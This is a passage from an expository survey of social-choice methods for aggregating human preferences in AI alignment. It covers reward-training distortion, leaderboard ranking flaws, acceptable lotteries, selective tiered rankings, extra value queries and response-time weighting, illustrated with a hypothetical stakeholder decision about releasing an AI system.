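In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the original model produces. They analyse a version of reward training that clips the rewards. In a setting they consider representative, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to ηB, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of answers. If the distributions match, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate. Their lay summary concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make reward training break down.

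Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and their theorems are compatible, but the papers differ on which cases should guide the choice of method. Gölz and colleagues want a guarantee that holds whatever annotators compare, and only Nash learning provides one. Oko and colleagues regard an extreme mismatch as the exception. Their more optimistic result is probably reliable for engineers who collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, but less reassuring for those who reuse comparisons of another model's answers.

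Leaderboards have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers, ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to those comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that if the choices of the two models in each pair are correlated, another model's average utility can exceed the top-ranked model's by an arbitrarily large factor. They find this worrying because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

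### Linear utilities and separate groups

Ge and colleagues think voters may report their true order without errors, so they look for structure in the utilities instead. Each option has d non-negative features that sum to 1, each person has d non-negative weights that sum to 1, and a person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features. They also assume the options are varied enough to represent everyone's concerns.

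Ge and colleagues' bounds depend on the number of features, d, but not on the number of options. If the rule knows the features, the best lottery rule has distortion of order √d. Fixed rules can't do better than order d², and Ge and colleagues propose one that achieves d³. Their rule shortlists the option that scores highest on each feature, then takes a plurality vote on the shortlist. Everyone has a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the option shortlisted for that feature scores at least 1/d on it, so each person's favourite on the shortlist is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner gets at least a 1/d share of the votes, so its total value to all n people is at least n/d³.

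This model also handles near-duplicates well. Under the unit-sum assumption, if someone added L′, a near-duplicate of L, a regulator who had given all 100 points to L would have to divide them between the two, even though nothing about the regulator had changed. With linear utilities, L keeps its value and the bound stays the same. But text embeddings can have thousands of features, so even √d may be large. Some of an answer's value may also not be a weighted sum of its features.

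The average loss can be low even when one group's loss is large. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a model that gives users different answers depending on their groups. With one comparison per user, the method achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group named in advance, even if the groups overlap. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller. If almost all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

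Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Personal answers make this lower distortion possible, but a decision to release a system must have one outcome for everyone. A developer can't release the system to its users and withhold it from the affected group, because its side effects reach people who never use it.

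### Testing the measure

Distortion measures a rule by its worst case, which can favour strange choices. Gölz and colleagues object that without errors in voting, the measure leads to "some unnatural prescriptions", such as preferring plurality to Borda. In the release decision, an equal draw among all four plans has a worst ratio of 2 on the 0–100 scale, while choosing S has a worst ratio of 3. Yet the draw has a lower expected total than S in both cases, with 240 against 255 in case 1 and 179 against 295 in case 2. The draw does better than S under other utilities, which the stakeholders may be very unlikely to have.

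A group can choose a lottery based on the rankings its members submitted, without guarding against every other possible set of rankings. Ebadian and colleagues provide a linear program that finds the lottery with the lowest distortion for the submitted rankings. It took under 150 seconds on simulated elections with 1,000 people and 60 options. But distortion is still measured under the worst utilities that fit those rankings, however implausible they are. A group that had some idea which utilities were likely could do better by maximising the expected total utility.

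Normalising the utilities is a more serious problem, because it compares people's welfare without any evidence. Ge and colleagues describe their version as giving all voters equal influence. In the two cases, as with the rescaled returns from policies, everyone's step from worst to best counts equally. That is wrong if the system could ruin the affected group's lives but only delay the developer's revenue. If we triple the affected group's points in case 2, W has 305 points and ties with S, and with any larger multiple W is the best plan. Multiplying the points doesn't change the stakeholders' rankings, and normalising the scores again would undo it.

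The two standard assumptions can give different results for the same preferences. Suppose one person cares only about F, while another likes S, L and W equally and thinks F worthless. If both people's utilities run from 0 to 1, all four options have a total of 1. If each person's utilities must add up to 1, F still has a total of 1, but the others drop to 1/3 because the second person's utility is split among three options, which reduces that person's influence.

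Not everyone who compares welfare wants to maximise the total. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash welfare, one of the measures in the warehouse experiment, is higher for the answer that everyone likes equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat total welfare as one of several possible aims, and they illustrate the consequences with people's preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

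A strict ordinalist rejects this way of measuring lost welfare. If comparing one person's gains with another's is meaningless, as Arrow held, then the totals in the tables are meaningless too. A distortion of 3 would describe only the numbers a theorist chose to add up, not any welfare that a rule had lost.

That position is consistent, but rejecting totals isn't enough to reach it. Leximin, which uses only comparisons of welfare levels, also picks L in case 1 and S in case 2. In case 1, the lowest score is 85 for L and 5 for S. In case 2, the lowest score is 5 for both, but the second-lowest is 95 for S and 5 for L. Someone who thinks the affected group is worse off under S in case 1 than anybody is under L already has a reason to treat the two cases differently, and no rule that uses only rankings can do so.

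## Adding a little information beyond rankings

The two cases in the last section have the same rankings, but we can distinguish them by also asking stakeholders what they would accept. Suppose each stakeholder accepts anything that it scores at 45 or more on its own 0–100 scale. In case 1, licensed-only release (L) is the only plan that everyone accepts. In case 2, no plan is acceptable to everyone, but everyone accepts a coin toss between staged release (S) and withholding (W). The toss has an expected score of 47.5 for the developer, 50 for the users and the regulator, and 52.5 for the affected group.

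### A lottery that everyone accepts

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, build a procedure on answers like these, without using rankings. Each stakeholder has a utility for every option and a threshold, and accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches the threshold. The procedure has no access to these numbers. It proposes lotteries, receives yes-or-no answers, and must finish with either a lottery that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists.

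In their three-option example, the last column gives the expected utility of a lottery with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%.

| Stakeholder | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Somebody rejects each option on its own, but all three stakeholders accept the lottery.

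The procedure finds such a lottery by looking for the point at which a stakeholder's answer changes. Stakeholder 1 accepts option 1 and rejects option 3, so the procedure offers mixtures of the two, and after each answer it halves the range where the change could lie. It finds that the stakeholder accepts a mixture when option 1 has a probability of at least 50%. Because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable lotteries is flat, and with m options, m − 1 such points determine the whole boundary. If the utilities and thresholds are multiples of some small number ε, finding these points takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions.

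With n stakeholders, the procedure works out a person's full boundary only when that person rejects a proposal. The next proposal is a lottery that satisfies every boundary found so far. In the worst case, the procedure needs on the order of n² + nm log(1/ε) questions. A randomised version needs only a small fraction of the boundaries when n is much larger than m³ log n, so it helps with thousands of stakeholders but not with four. In any procedure that is always correct, the number of questions must grow with n and with log(1/ε). A good guess about who will be hardest to satisfy reduces the number of questions, and the answer is correct even if the guess is bad.

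If two people prefer different options and each insists that their favourite gets at least a 60% chance, no lottery satisfies both. Choo and colleagues take such a result to mean that the available options are inadequate, so the group should add a safeguard or a safer mode instead of searching longer for a compromise. In case 2, the developer's and the affected group's scores add up to at most 100 under any lottery. If both needed more than 50, the group would have to redesign one of the plans.

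The procedure never compares utilities between stakeholders, so multiplying one stakeholder's utilities and threshold by ten doesn't change the result. But it assumes that each stakeholder maximises expected utility, so anyone who accepts two lotteries must also accept every mixture of them. A user who could plan around either S or L might reject a coin toss between them because it makes planning impossible. Some stakeholders who judge lotteries by a quantile do fit the model. For example, someone who accepts a lottery whenever the unacceptable plans have a combined chance of at most 10% behaves as if acceptable plans had a utility of 1, the others 0, and the threshold were 0.9.

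The probabilities can also set how much each option is used. Choo and colleagues suggest sending 90% of a system's traffic to a strong but riskier model and 10% to a robust fallback, which is easier to defend than choosing one model to release at random.

### Who benefits from a veto

A threshold lets each stakeholder in the release decision block any outcome, which none of them could do alone under the proportional veto core, so the source of the thresholds matters a great deal. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a proposal against the current system or a policy they approved earlier. If nobody has released the system yet, the baseline is W. The affected group likes W best, so it would reject any lottery that gave another plan a chance, and W would be the only acceptable result in both cases. If the system were already public, the developer could protect full release (F) in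 the same way. Unanimity with this kind of baseline favours whoever already has what they want, however much the others would gain from a change.

Thresholds also give stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. In case 2, suppose everyone's true threshold is 45. An acceptable lottery can then give W a probability as low as 41%. If the affected group claims to need 55, W must have at least 53%. If it claims to need 56, no acceptable lottery exists. A stakeholder who knows the others' limits can therefore change the result substantially by exaggerating, but one who misjudges those limits may end the negotiation.

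A group that can't satisfy everyone might look for the lottery that the most stakeholders would accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, even with full knowledge of the utilities and thresholds. This is an obstacle only for large groups. With four stakeholders, there are fifteen possible coalitions, and a computer can check each one.

### Leaving disputed options unranked

Another way to deal with disagreement is to report it. In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun (2025) ask people only for ordinary comparisons. Their method sorts the options into tiers and ranks two options only if they are in different tiers. The group sets a dissent parameter below one half, which is the largest share of people that any comparison in the result may overrule.

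If the share of people who prefer X to Y exceeds the dissent parameter, the result can't put Y above X. When this restriction applies in both directions, X and Y must share a tier. Options linked in a circle by such restrictions must also share a tier. In one of the paper's examples, five people rank four items. With a dissent parameter of zero, the result only places A and B above C and D, which everybody agrees on. At 40%, it becomes a complete ranking.

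The method does not compare welfare between people, but it gives little help to the four stakeholders in the release decision. S ties with L, L ties with F, and F ties with W. This chain of ties puts all four plans in a single tier at every permitted level of dissent. If a second regulator joined with the same ranking as the first, a dissent parameter of 40% would give the complete order L, S, W, F, but any lower value would still give a single tier. The single tier accurately reflects the group's division, but the group still has to choose a plan. Kadekodi and colleagues accept that elections need a winner and recommend the method for tasks such as funding grants, where a committee can choose how many proposals to support after seeing the tiers.

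The method handles near-duplicates well. Adding an option can merge tiers but can never reverse the order of two existing options. If a majority prefers one option to every other, that option stands alone in the top tier once the dissent parameter is high enough. If the method treats missing answers as ties, collecting those answers later can't reverse any comparison it has made.

Kadekodi and colleagues tested selective aggregation on five datasets. With as much dissent as the method allows, it found a single top option in four datasets but a complete ranking in only one. That ranking, of ten kinds of sushi rated by 5,000 people, required a dissent parameter of 48%. When the method combined five published rankings of 20 US law schools, it put Stanford and Yale together at the top. For 175 computer science departments, it left 95.5% of pairs unranked. When the researchers removed a tenth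 of the answers, none of the method's comparisons reversed, whereas the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking with the least total disagreement, reversed 29.5% of its law school comparisons on average. The test favours selective aggregation somewhat, because merging two tiers doesn't count as a reversal.

They also used the method to train a small model to detect toxic chatbot conversations. They trained it on five people's labels and tested it on the labels of 118 others. The model disagreed with a held-out person 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on Borda-style labels. These rates give equal weight to missed toxic conversations and false alarms. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from having more than two levels of toxicity to learn from. They acknowledge that the method is a poor match for the usual language-model data. If each annotator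 judges only a few pairs, most answers are missing and everything may end up in one tier.

### A few numbers from each person

If the aim is to maximise total welfare, the missing information is strength of preference, and the direct way to get it is to ask. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, keep the full rankings and add a few questions per person. Some ask what an option is worth, and others ask whether one option is at least, say, twice as good as another. The simplest version asks for the value of each person's top λ options and picks the option with the highest total. With m options, its distortion is at most

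1 + (m − 1)/λ.

For four options, that is 4 with one question and 2.5 with two. Both figures hold even without the limits on utilities that a fixed ranking-only rule needs.

Their more efficient rules search each ranking for the lowest-ranked option worth at least a given fraction of the favourite. A simplified version works on the release decision, using two yes-or-no questions per stakeholder to find which plans it considers at least half as good as its favourite. In case 1, L meets this threshold for all four stakeholders, S for three, and each other plan for two. In case 2, S meets it for three, F for two, and L and W for one each. Choosing the plan that meets the threshold for the most stakeholders therefore gives L in case 1 and S in case 2, which are also the plans with the highest totals.

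Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, settle how much a fixed number of questions can achieve. With n people, m options and λ questions about value per person, the best possible distortion is of the order of

min(n, m)^(1/λ).

Suppose there are 1,000 options and at least as many people. Ignoring constant factors, asking each person one question gives a distortion of about 1,000, two questions give 32, and three give 10. Amanatidis and colleagues had already shown that on the order of (log m)² questions per person, where m is the number of options, keep the distortion below a constant, however large m is. They also prove that people don't have to answer precisely, since errors of up to a constant factor worsen the guarantees by only another constant factor.

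The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In Ebadian and Shah's procedure for assigning offices to doctors, each doctor first states how much their favourite office is worth to them. Starting with those who gave the highest values, the doctors then take turns choosing from a list that contains several copies of each office, and each states how much the chosen office is worth. Later rounds offer fewer copies. The procedure then treats the stated values as minimums and picks the assignment with the highest total.

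Value questions bring back the problem of scale, because their guarantees depend on everyone's numbers being in the same unit. A doctor who inflates their first answer chooses earlier in the next round and counts for more in the final total.

Questions about ratios don't require a common unit, but they do require a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to every score in the two cases, the differences between plans stay the same, but every stakeholder now considers every plan at least half as good as their favourite. To turn answers about ratios into a guarantee on total welfare, Amanatidis and colleagues use the unit-sum assumption, which already involves comparing welfare between people.

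Even honest people may struggle with such questions. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes numerical valuations as error-prone and mentally demanding to collect. One response is to look for rules that do better when the numbers are accurate and keep most or all of their worst-case guarantee when the numbers are wrong, as *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) does.

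### A second comparison from each annotator

Language-model developers usually collect comparisons from annotators without recording who made each one. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask what a second comparison from the same person would add.

Suppose annotators care about whether answers are long or short and formal or informal. In one population, half want long, formal answers and half want short, informal ones. In another, tastes in length and formality are unrelated and spread evenly in every direction. Every comparison splits both populations 50–50, so asking each person for one comparison can't distinguish them. Asking each person for two can, because everyone in the first population who prefers long answers also prefers formal ones, while only half of those in the second do. The difference matters to a group that wants to avoid dividing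 people, since a long, formal answer divides the first population more sharply.

Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility but gives no reliable information about how unequal the utilities are. Given enough people, a designer can learn the whole distribution of preferences by asking each person for two comparisons, or by asking a single question that lets people say whether they strongly prefer one answer. The designer can then subtract a penalty for inequality from the average utility, or choose several answers that together serve different kinds of people.

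The first of these results is consistent with the earlier finding that comparisons don't identify average welfare, because it depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the designer can create a comparison that tests any combination of features. The second is that the squares of each person's weights on the features add up to 1, so nobody can care ten times as much as somebody else about everything. The second assumption is an interpersonal comparison, although no annotator has to make it.

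Another small change is to ask people for the best of three answers. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under suitable conditions, such choices reveal almost everything about how preferences vary. For example, three-way choices can distinguish near-duplicates from unrelated answers even when the pairwise results are the same. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among S, L and L′. S gets half of the three-way choices if L and L′ are interchangeable, but a third if people's opinions of the three are unrelated.

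### How long people take to choose

An annotator's computer can also record response times, at almost no cost. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) interpret these times with the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology. In this model, a person comparing two answers accumulates noisy evidence, choosing the first answer if the total reaches b and the second if it reaches −b. The total drifts at a speed v, the utility of the first answer minus that of the second. Strong preferences therefore produce quick choices. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a probability σ(2bv) of choosing the first answer.

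In the last section's example, a minority strongly preferred answer A and a majority slightly preferred B, so each won half the comparisons. Under the drift-diffusion model, the majority would take more than four times as long to choose, on average, as the minority. Response times would therefore provide information about preference strength that is missing from the choices alone.

Echenique and colleagues find a weight for each response time, large for quick choices and small for slow ones. If we count a choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by its weight, the result averages to v, whatever v is. Averaging over many annotators then gives the population's average difference in utility, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. The value of b doesn't have to be known in advance, because it can be estimated from the fastest responses. With linear utilities and enough data, the distortion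 falls to 1, below the limit for choices without response times.

Real data give weaker support. In an earlier experiment, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. Echenique and colleagues tried to recover the group's average preference from anonymous samples and scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the target, where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, their method scored about 0.998, while the standard fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the problem had only two features. Comparing two long answers from a language model is a very different task, and standard datasets don't yet include response times.

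The method also assumes that all annotators have the same b, or are equally cautious. A cautious annotator with strong preferences would look like someone who barely cares. Even if all annotators were equally cautious, the model measures each person's utility relative to the noise in their thinking and treats that noise as equal for everyone. List's argument about facial expressions and heartbeats applies to response times too. And if annotators learned that quick answers count for more, they could exaggerate their preferences by clicking quickly.

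### Ranking the differences

Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, asks for strength of preference without numbers, by asking whether someone prefers a to b more than they prefer c to d. The answers give each person a second ranking, of the differences between options, which contains much more information than the ranking of the options. With four options and no ties, there are 24 possible rankings of the options but 384 possible rankings of the differences.

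To combine these lists, Gerasimou adds a rule for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. If a difference stands higher on one person's list than another difference does on someone else's, the first person's preference counts as stronger. An option's score from each person is the position of its largest advantage over any other option, counting up from 1 for the smallest difference. The group picks the option with the highest total. If neighbouring options are always equally far apart, this is the same as Borda's rule, but otherwise it can separate options that tie under Borda's rule. In an example with four people, options a, b and c each get 7 points under Borda's rule, and d gets 3. The new scores are 16 for a, 19 for b, 15 for c and 6 for d, so b wins.

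The rule also picks the plan with the highest total in both release cases. Some differences there are tied, but the rule requires lists with the same number of distinct steps. If we break the ties by changing the scores very slightly, L beats S by one point in case 1, and S beats L by at least two points in case 2, whichever way we break them.

Gerasimou defends the comparison between people as a way of treating everyone's list equally when nothing else is known about them. It is still a substantial assumption. In case 2, tripling the affected group's scores brought W level with S in total welfare, but the rule gives the same result because the order of the group's differences is unchanged.

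A related example shows that the assumption can also lead to the wrong conclusion about who gains more when utilities are comparable. Three people each get one of the items a, b and c. The first values them at 53, 38 and 9, the second at 46, 33 and 21, and the third at 20, 30 and 50. The third should get c. The first would gain 15 from having a instead of b, and the second would gain 13, so total utility is highest if the first gets a. But the difference between a and b is the smallest of the three differences for the first person and the middle one for the second, so under Gerasimou's comparison the second person gets a.
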